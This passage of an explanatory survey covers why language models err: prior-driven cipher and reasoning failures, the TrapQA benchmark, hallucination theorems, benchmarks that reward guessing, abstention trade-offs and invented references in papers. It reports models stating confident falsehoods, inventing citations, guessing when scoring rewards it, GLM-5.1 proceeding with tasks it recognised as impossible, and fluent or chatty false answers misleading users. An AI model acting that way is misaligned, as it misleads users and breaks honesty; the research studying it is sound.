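Models also do better on tasks that appear often in training text, because practice makes the likelihood more accurate. Rot-13 is about 60 times as common online as the same cipher with a shift of two. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, which Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of two. When it had barely learned a shift, it got almost no usable evidence from the prompt, so the prior determined the answer and it sometimes wrote a famous line instead of the decoded sentence. For example, it turned an encoded sentence about a doctor of humanities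 into the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the published version, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 to the models tested. Accuracy was significantly lower when the correct answer was improbable in all but two combinations of model and task, and in one of those two the model scored zero throughout. Improbable prompts affected accuracy much less, except when the task was to recall a public figure's birthday, which the model may never have learned.

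In all these experiments, the researchers asked for the answer directly. McCoy and colleagues compared easy cases with hard ones and did not argue that a model could never do the hard ones.

### Retests with written reasoning

Working step by step reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode a seven-letter string in a shift cipher one letter at a time. Its accuracy rose from near zero on most of the 25 shifts to an average of 32% across all of them. But accuracy still ranged from 26% when the answer was a nonsense string such as "xcbrouw" to 70% when it was a common word such as "shrines".

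GPT-4 was nearly perfect when the same problem used numbers instead of letters. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that it could do the reasoning the cipher requires. However, the number version is slightly easier because it doesn't require knowing the order of the alphabet.

The pattern of errors suggests several causes. Accuracy fell as the shift grew, as it would if each extra step risked a slip. It rose again for shifts above 20, which a model can undo by counting forwards a few letters. It also jumped at 13, the most familiar shift, although undoing it takes 13 steps in either direction, more than the shorter route for any other shift.

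In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated part of the original study on a preview of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. On rot-13 it scored 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. Its lower score was close to GPT-4's best, but the gap between its two scores was no smaller than GPT-4's.

Rare tasks gave o1 far less trouble than they gave GPT-4. It was almost perfect at joining the second letters of words, a task on which GPT-4 had scored 3%. But o1 still did worse on rare tasks when the test was harder. When every word in a list began with "i", it was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also tended to write more reasoning when the answer was improbable, which indicates that those problems were harder for it even when its final answer was right.

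McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias could enter at two points. The model generates each line of reasoning as text, so the prior affects every step. If the model then compares several lines of reasoning, it may favor the one that ends in a plausible-looking answer. They propose handing such work to a program that doesn't use probabilities, such as Python code.

### TrapQA: checking that the model knew

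An error on a cipher may just mean that the model is bad at ciphers. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate missing knowledge from a failure to use it. Their benchmark, TrapQA, has one part about scientists and one about everyday decisions. The models had no web search or other tools.

For the questions about scientists, the researchers collected 9,090 profiles from Wikipedia, removed the names and looked for the most similar pairs. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fitted both people and added a fact that ruled out one of them. ChatGPT then filtered out faulty questions, leaving 2,925.

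One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture, became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Edward Witten, the correct answer, and Albert Einstein. In separate conversations, Hu and colleagues also asked the model whether each man had received the prize. If it got both right and still chose Einstein, they counted the error as a failure to use information it had. As a further control, they repeated each question with both people's profiles in the prompt.

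| Model | Thinking | Errors, names only | Errors when both checks were right | Errors, profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | high | 3.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 0% |
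| DeepSeek V3.2 | none | 37.2% | 34.5% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0% |

Between 36% and 80% of each model's errors came after two correct checks. At most 5.5% came when the model had failed both.

Those figures probably overstate how much the models knew, because a model can pass a yes-or-no check by guessing. If a model knows one of the two facts and guesses the other evenly, it will pass both checks half the time and only one check the other half. The number of questions where a model passed exactly one check is therefore a rough estimate of the number where it passed both by luck. With high thinking, lucky guesses could account for all 66 of Claude's errors after two correct checks and about 133 of GPT-5.2's 159, but only about 18 of Gemini's 74. Models also fail checks because of firm mistaken beliefs, which would mean that luck explains fewer errors. The evidence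 for unused knowledge is still strongest for Gemini, but Gemini made the fewest errors, and a few dozen faulty questions could distort a total that small.

Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame from the length, page views and external links of their Wikipedia page. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Claude with low thinking, for example, erred on 17% of those questions and 34% of the others. The errors therefore do not come from a simple preference for famous names. Hu and colleagues infer that the misleading association is more specific, linking a person to an award or an institution. A simpler explanation is that models know more about famous people and so can rule them out more easily.

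### Walking to the car wash

In TrapQA's everyday part, each prompt contains or clearly implies the fact that decides the answer. These questions are patterned on a puzzle that spread early in 2026: "The car wash is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive?" Many language models recommended walking, though the car has to be there. Text advising people to walk short distances is far more common than text about moving a car 50 metres.

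*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) classified the wrong answers to a version of this puzzle. In about 70% of them, the model treated the puzzle purely as a question about distance. In about 10%, it acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

Hu and colleagues wrote 500 questions of this kind, starting from a database of words that people associate with each other. In one, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brake battery, and the model must choose between towing the trailer there and walking over without it. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning chose the wrong answer 36.4% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2%, GPT-5.2 8.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%.

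Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, report much higher failure rates on newer models, but they designed their test to produce failures. Each of its 1,145 prompts asks for a plan or calculation that depends on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. They tried draft prompts on a strong reasoning model and rewrote those that didn't trap it. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases, while GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%. Eight of the twelve models avoided it in less than 30% of cases.

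The models could usually answer correctly when Wu and colleagues asked about the same common sense without the misleading task. Some of the failures look more like obedience than a preference for familiar wording. On 44% of the prompts, GLM-5.1 recognised that the task was impossible and went ahead anyway.

Changing the prompt can be enough to bring the knowledge out. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved the car-wash puzzle in 100 of 100 attempts when its instructions imposed structured reasoning. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, it solved the puzzle in 0 of 20 attempts with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

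### Learned statistics or sensible guessing

Relying on a prior is often right. If people mostly encode ordinary sentences, a decoder that misreads one word in 1,000 should answer "own", and it will be right about ten times out of eleven. McCoy and colleagues note that the same habit lets a model fix typos. It causes errors on their test because the test is full of sentences that almost nobody writes, and because the model decodes imprecisely even though a cipher leaves no real uncertainty for the prior to settle.

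The prior very probably comes from pretraining, because GPT-4's accuracy followed how common a shift was far more closely than how much counting it required. The match is imperfect, since GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three than with 13, the most common shift. McCoy and colleagues also had to estimate frequencies from public web text, and neither they nor Hu and colleagues tested whether changing the training text would change the errors.

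Hu and colleagues offer a proof that a common association can overpower the correct one, but its main version assumes that the prompt doesn't help the model choose between them. The more common association then wins almost by definition. In an extension, the prompt can raise or lower each association's weight by up to a factor of B, and the common one still wins if it is more than B² times as frequent. With B = 10, that means more than 100 times as frequent. Nobody has measured B or the frequency ratio for a real model.

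Writing one token at a time is not the cause of the bias toward familiar wording. McCoy and colleagues expect it in any system that models the distribution of text, which would include one that filled in a whole sentence at once.

Longer reasoning should help to the extent that it makes the evidence from the prompt more precise, and the results are uneven, as this predicts. On the scientist questions, it cut Claude's errors by about three quarters and DeepSeek's by more than two thirds. GPT-5.2 barely improved, and Gemini made 19 more errors with high thinking than with low, a difference small enough to be chance. Putting the profiles in the prompt helped far more, removing every error in six of the eight settings. This suggests that the difficult step is recalling the deciding fact, and more reasoning helps with that only if the model checks the fact.

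## Why next-word prediction produces confident false statements

Some errors in TrapQA came from models that probably had the deciding fact but did not use it. Models also give confident answers about things they never learned. In November 2025 researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek wrote "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the three said it didn't know. A plausible, confidently worded falsehood like these is called a *hallucination*.

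*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a September 2025 preprint by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, gives a two-part explanation for confident false statements. Pretraining leads a model to produce falsehoods even if the training text contains none, and developers then compare models on tests that reward guessing. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

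### The is-it-valid test

The first part is a theorem about a finite set of plausible texts, divided into a set V of valid texts and a set E of texts that contain an error. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text comes from a distribution p that produces only valid texts, which is the most favourable case for the model. The trained model's distribution is p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to texts in E.

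The theorem compares writing valid texts with recognising them. In the *is-it-valid test*, a program shows one text at a time. Half the time it draws the text from p, so the text is valid. Otherwise it picks a text from E, with every error equally likely. The test-taker has to say which kind it is. Any language model can take the test if we count a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. Let err_iiv be the share of texts that it misjudges. Then

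err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is a calibration gap. If T is the set of texts above the threshold, δ is the difference between how often the model writes texts in T, p̂(T), and how often they occur in the training distribution, p(T).

Suppose the texts are the 365 possible statements of one person's birthday, of which one is true. A model that has never encountered the date gives each statement a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies them all as errors. It is wrong only about the true statement, but that statement makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 0.5. No text is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate when generating statements is 364/365, also 99.7%.

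The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the model's mistakes on the test are false texts to which it gives too high a probability. Each of these appears on the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|. So the model writes these false texts at least twice as often as it misjudges them on the test.

Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the model rates too low. Let B be the set of all texts below the threshold. Every text from p is valid and the test draws from p half the time, so these mistakes occur at a rate of p(B)/2. By the definition of δ, the model gives the texts in B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. The valid texts in B have at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. Errors must therefore have the remaining probability,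 which is at least p(B) − |V|/|E| − δ. Adding this bound to the one for texts above the threshold gives the theorem.

The bound holds for any model, but it guarantees errors only when δ, the model's calibration error, is small. Pretraining usually keeps δ small because minimizing log loss favors calibrated predictions.

A model can avoid errors by giving up calibration. Suppose the training text contains the person's birthday 80% of the time and "I don't know" 20% of the time. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. It misjudges the true date, which makes up 40% of the test, so the first term of the bound is twice that share, or 0.8. The model also writes "I don't know" 100% of the time instead of 20%, so δ is 0.8 too, and the bound allows an error rate of zero.

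The proof does not refer to tokens or to the order in which text is written, so the theorem also applies to a system that writes a whole sentence at once, provided it is trained to match the distribution of text. Kalai and colleagues remark that, ignoring computation, predicting one word at a time matters no more than the fact that people speak one word at a time. On this account, changing the way a model generates text would not remove hallucinations of this kind.

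### Facts that appear only once

The theorem's lower bound on the error rate depends on how hard the is-it-valid test is. The test is easy for spelling, because the patterns that distinguish "Greetings" from "Greatings" recur throughout the training text. A good model almost never misjudges such cases, so err_iiv is near zero and the bound allows an error rate of zero. This is why a model can spell every word correctly even when it invents a person's career.

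Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing many of them doesn't help predict someone else's. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The theory also gives an estimate of how many such errors to expect. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. If we removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining text didn't include that person's birthday. The next birthday statement from the same source is similar to the removed one, so it has about a 20% chance of concerning someone whose birthday isn't in the training text. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating what a sample has missed. A calibrated model gives dates as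 often as the training text does, and its chance of getting an unseen birthday right is 1 in 365, so it should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

The estimate leaves out three corrections. The exact bound subtracts 2/|E|, which is half a percentage point for birthdays, as well as δ and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For 100 million examples the last correction is 1.5 points, so a calibrated model's error rate must be at least 18%. For 1,000 examples it is more than 100 points, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model need not do much worse than the estimate.

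The calculation assumes that each fact can be written in only one way and that users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. The error rate will be lower than the estimate for users who ask mostly about celebrities and higher for those who ask about their neighbours. Country capitals appear many times in the training text, so the estimate for them is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

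A model can also fail the is-it-valid test because its design doesn't suit the task. A model that uses only the previous two words cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "She lost it and was completely out of", because its only input is "out of". If "She" and "He" are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. The bigram model in the first section likewise could not take into account that Rome was the subject. Counting letters is similarly hard because models process tokens, not individual letters. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials.

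### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could fix many of these errors by teaching a model to say "I don't know". The model would then be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, since it would decline more often than the training text does, but users would not mind. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how developers measure progress. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores 0.01 points on average, while declining scores zero, so declining is never the best choice.

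"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies to real users' requests out of 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a reply with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

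| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first two rows, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt encourages guessing, GPT-5-mini also guesses, and its accuracy is higher than o4-mini's.

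Examiners have long discouraged guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, a guess with probability q of being right earns q − (1 − q)L on average, which is positive only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an *open rubric*. The model can then guess when the penalty is low and hold back when it is high.

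They tested the idea in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all the SimpleQA questions and penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also tried a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it says "I don't know". In this table, the first figure in each cell is the average score without this check and the second is the score with it:

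| Model | Penalty 0, not stated | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, so a developer who cares about accuracy would leave it out. When the prompt states a penalty for wrong answers, the check raises every score. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the prompt stated the penalty, so they would have done better by declining every question. Claude's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt set the penalty for errors to zero, so by default it had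 been declining some questions it could have answered correctly.

This is good evidence about which scoring rules would reward a developer for reducing hallucinations. It is weaker evidence that scoring rules are why hallucinations persist, because nobody trained a model under the new rules to see whether it hallucinated less. The gains in the third column come from a different procedure. Declining to answer is pointless when errors aren't penalized, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge a practical limit, that users seldom say how confident they want a model to be before it answers.

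### Other arguments that hallucination is inevitable

In 2024, Kalai and Vempala proved that calibrated language models must hallucinate. The 2025 preprint extended this theorem, and Das and Srivastava (2026) restate the original in *Innovation*. A calibrated model hallucinates at roughly the rate of the *missing mass*, the probability that the source of the training text produces a statement that the training text doesn't contain. The 2024 theorem did not include prompts or the option of saying "I don't know", and under its basic assumptions it no longer guaranteed hallucination once the training text was large enough.

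In Das and Srivastava's framework, giving up calibration doesn't prevent hallucination in a model that *innovates*, meaning that it gives any probability to a statement outside its training text. Suppose there are at most K true statements, and U statements that the training text doesn't contain, all equally likely to be true as far as the text reveals. Then the chance that any particular one of these is true is at most K/U. With a million truths and a trillion unseen statements, that is one in a million. A model that innovates therefore almost certainly hallucinates, and on average nearly all the probability it gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. More training text doesn't help as long as the model keeps innovating. Within this framework, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only by limiting itself to statements in its training text.

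The argument depends mostly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This suits birthdays but not arithmetic, because a model that has learned to multiply can write 17 × 23 = 391 without having read it. Das and Srivastava also define a fact as any statement that the source could produce, so a true sentence that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination for a model trained only on Wikipedia. Their experiment used small n-gram models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and asked human and automated judges whether each output could be a review. The share of sentences that were new closely tracked the share that the judges rejected. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on whether statements are true could reduce hallucination without stopping innovation. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem got such feedback from Lean, and wrote thousands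 of new theorems that are true.

Storage limits can produce hallucinations even if the training text states every true fact. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model that has to accept a list of known random facts and reject everything else. With unlimited memory, the model would make no errors. The paper proves that if the model has only a limited number of bits for each fact, the best strategy under log loss is to give every fact the same high confidence, give that same confidence to a small share of falsehoods, and give all other falsehoods zero confidence.

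If the model can store b bits per fact, it accepts a share 2⁻ᵇ of false statements. With 10 bits per birthday, it would accept one false date in 1,024. Each person has 364 possible false birthdays, so for about one person in three, the model would give a false date the same confidence as the true one. With 20 bits, this would happen for about one person in 2,900. A stricter confidence threshold does not help, because any threshold that excludes these false dates also excludes the true ones.

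Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. As the theorem predicts, the models gave a group of false strings the same high confidence as the true ones. Fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on book identification numbers gave a similar result. Large models have far more memory, and each extra bit per fact halves the error. But Guo and Li argue that little of that memory goes to random facts, because using it for grammar and reasoning lowers the training loss more. They also note that a model that looks facts up doesn't need to store them.

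Other research examines a trade-off between *consistency*, producing only valid texts, and *breadth*, being able to produce the full range of them. Suppose a learner sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the rule behind them could be "even numbers" or "powers of two". It can safely continue with 32, which fits both rules. Producing 6 risks an error, but never producing it means missing a valid number if the rule is "even numbers". Kalai and colleagues summarise results by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and others, which show that for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid texts or miss some valid ones, for example by abstaining.

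Some researchers have also argued that false statements are inevitable because of the halting problem, a classic result that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It follows that no model can judge every statement correctly, but a model that answers "I don't know" in the hard cases has not said anything false.

All of these arguments allow for abstention. A model that always declines to answer never hallucinates, and neither does one that only repeats sentences from an accurate training text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is an unintended result of training objectives and incentives, not an inherent defect of language models. They are logically right, and "hallucination is inevitable" is false without a condition such as "for a calibrated model" or "for a model that says anything new". But their theorem does not show how much a model must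 give up to avoid hallucinating.

### The price of saying "I don't know"

A model that can tell which of its answers are wrong can withhold them without losing any correct ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that models often cannot tell, and that good calibration doesn't imply that they can. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to withhold. It lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

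The usual measure of discrimination is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues found that published values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its right answers. If the 5% is a share of all questions, the model would go from 75 right and 25 wrong answers per 100 questions to 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 unanswered.

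| AUROC | Valid answers lost in cutting errors from 25% to 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% |

The 52% comes from a simulation, and several of the published values behind it come from models as old as GPT-4. A newer model that is better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones would lose fewer correct answers. The table still shows why a developer might keep some hallucinations even under a scoring rule that penalises them moderately. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the simulated model scores 75 − 25 = 50 points if it answers everything and 36 − 5 = 31 if it cuts its errors to 5%. With a penalty of 3, it scores 0 if it answers everything and 21 if it cuts its errors.

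Yona and colleagues propose that models should express doubt rather than only answer or decline. They define a hallucination as a *confident* error, so a wrong answer presented as a guess does not count. They want the wording to match the model's own uncertainty about each answer, so that "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. This is easier than knowing whether an answer is true, because it depends only on the model. Under this definition, the number of hallucinations can fall without any answer becoming more accurate, but users gain a warning they can act on. The proposal does not address wrong answers that the model would repeat every time, which Yona and colleagues call "honest mistakes".

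### How often current models hallucinate

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests what models can recall about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, subtracting points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets zero. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026 that leaves out the questions that had become too easy.

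Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it gets about 12% wrong and gives no answer, or only a partial one, to the remaining 9%. That means it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. This fits the claim by Yona and colleagues that most progress on factual questions has come from models knowing more, rather than from models recognising what they don't know.

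Artificial Analysis also publishes a *hallucination rate*, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct. By the calculation above, Fable's rate is a little over half. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A low rate does not require much knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. The rate also doesn't measure how many right answers the model withheld.

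Even so, the Gemini figures are the best evidence so far that hallucination is not inevitable in practice. When one of Google's leading models lacks the answer to one of these questions, it now almost always responds that it does not know. But the test covers only short questions with clear answers, not long texts such as biographies.

### Invented references

Citations of nonexistent papers were among the first hallucinations to become notorious. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references. According to *Science at LLM Speed*, they could not find 55% of the works GPT-3.5 cited and 18% of those GPT-4 cited.

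Errors in publication titles do not fit the estimate based on facts seen only once in training well. Authors advertise their publications, so most titles appear many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the errors occur because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, better models should make fewer of them even with the same training text.

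Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured how many invented references reach the scientific literature. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. A program looked up each title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real works never turn up in such searches because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the share of missing titles before chatbots became common as a baseline and attributed only the rise above it to language models.

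The share was stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from the middle of 2024. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Zhao and colleagues consider this a lower bound because their program counted only errors in titles.

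Most papers with invented references contain only a few among many real ones, which suggests that authors took suggestions from a chatbot and did not check them all. Fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more invented references (correlation 0.44). Real researchers named in invented references tend to be prominent, with 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. One would expect this from a model that is biased toward familiar text, because famous names are the most likely to follow a title in their field.

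The newest models seem to have largely stopped inventing references. For *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), two Stanford researchers repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each result, compared its level in September 2026 with the original, and called the finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. They found that 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had become stronger.

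The findings that language models invent references and miscount letters no longer hold for newer models. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference when given the prompts that Walters and Wilder had used. Newer models still hallucinate about niche subjects and show the reversal curse, but less than before. This pattern fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues, in which better models can overcome errors caused by poor representation but still struggle with facts that the training text barely mentions. Queen and Zou did not test that explanation.

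The two studies can both be right, partly because they cover different periods. Zhao and colleagues examined papers up to August 2025, so the models in those papers are at least a year older than the newest ones in the retest. Research on language models dates quickly, and Turner (2026) says in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* that a few months of peer review would probably have made the retest itself out of date.

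The two studies also measured different things, since Queen and Zou tested how often models invent references when asked for a literature review, and Zhao and colleagues counted the invented references that people left in their papers. A low rate can still produce a large count. If authors took a fifth of their references from a chatbot, and 2% of those were invented and went unchecked, 0.4% of all references would be false, which is about the rate on arXiv. A fall from 55% to 11% would be enough for the label "expired", and Queen and Zou report that some models still invent references. Many people use older or cheaper models than the two that did well on the test.

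Better models will not remove the invented references that authors have already published. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing untraceable references with the versions that journals later published, and 85% of the invented references remained.

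## How fluent wording hides errors from readers

Invented references probably get past moderators and journals partly because they look real, with an author, title, journal and year in the usual order. Many other errors in generated text are worded as fluently as the correct sentences around them.

Good prose from a human writer is some evidence of good content. People who are careful with their sentences are usually careful with their facts, and people who don't know a subject tend to write about it vaguely. If half the authors on a subject are reliable, and 90% of the reliable ones write polished prose compared with 30% of the unreliable ones, then 75% of the polished texts come from reliable authors (0.45 out of 0.60). But if a language model is right half the time, and its prose is polished 99% of the time whether it is right or wrong, then a polished answer is right 50% of the time,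 so the polish is no evidence that the answer is correct.

Language models are better at wording than at facts because they get far more training on wording. Every sentence in the training text is an example of grammar, and millions of biographies show how a biography is written. But a particular person's birthday may appear in only one document, which is one reason models invent birthdays. A sentence with the wrong date is as grammatical as one with the right date. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus surveys the strategies people use to judge familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new problem.

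### Why easy reading feels true

*Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth* (Vidotto, 2026) lists a bias in readers, the *truth effect*, among the reasons that fluent falsehoods convince people. Psychologists have known of it since 1977, when Lynn Hasher and colleagues found that people rated plausible statements as more likely to be true when the statements were repeated over several sessions. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easily readable ones true slightly more often.

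The usual explanation is that people use how easily they process a statement as a cue to whether it is true. Familiar statements are easier to process, and statements people meet often are more often true than random ones, so the cue is useful on average. It misleads when something other than familiarity, such as clear print or good prose, makes a statement easy to read.

These experiments changed repetition and print, not the quality of the writing. The effect of a chatbot's style needs separate tests.

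### Well-written errors against terse facts

Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports research by the university's communication scientists in which users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave false information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

Users rated the curt, correct chatbot and the fluent, false one equally, so both wording and correctness must have affected the ratings. The fluent chatbot's wording raised its score by as much as its false answers lowered it. Users may still have noticed some of its errors.

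Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) reports that researchers at Purdue University found misinformation in 52% of an early ChatGPT version's answers to 517 programming questions, yet programmers tended to trust the answers because they were polite and well written. Current models make far fewer programming errors, but that does not make the remaining ones easier to see.

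Fluent wording can hide errors from professional readers too. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three researchers scored the answers of four chatbots in three rounds, while two more scored the same answers and then analysed the first group's judgments. The first round covered real events such as the 2024 Olympics, the second covered everyday problems such as bus refunds, and the third included some questions about things that don't exist. Gemini described an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels in April 2025, which never took place, and listed its outcomes. It cited credible references, but they were about topics such a summit might have covered, not the summit itself.

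As the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues, such as structure and the presence of citations. They also confused criteria that the scoring forms kept separate, including correctness and relevance. Length may also have made answers seem better. On a bus passenger's rights after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat 386, but Oliveira and colleagues judged that Gemini's information was no better.

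All the participants in this small qualitative study were members of the research team. The questions and scoring forms changed from round to round, so tiredness, harder questions and different forms could each explain the drift towards surface cues. The study is still useful as a description of how careful readers make mistakes, because the participants all knew they were looking for errors.

### Friendly and conversational answers

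Fluency often comes with a friendly manner, and two experiments in 2026 tested the effect of that manner. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*. Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got a false answer, in either a highly conversational style or a less conversational one. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

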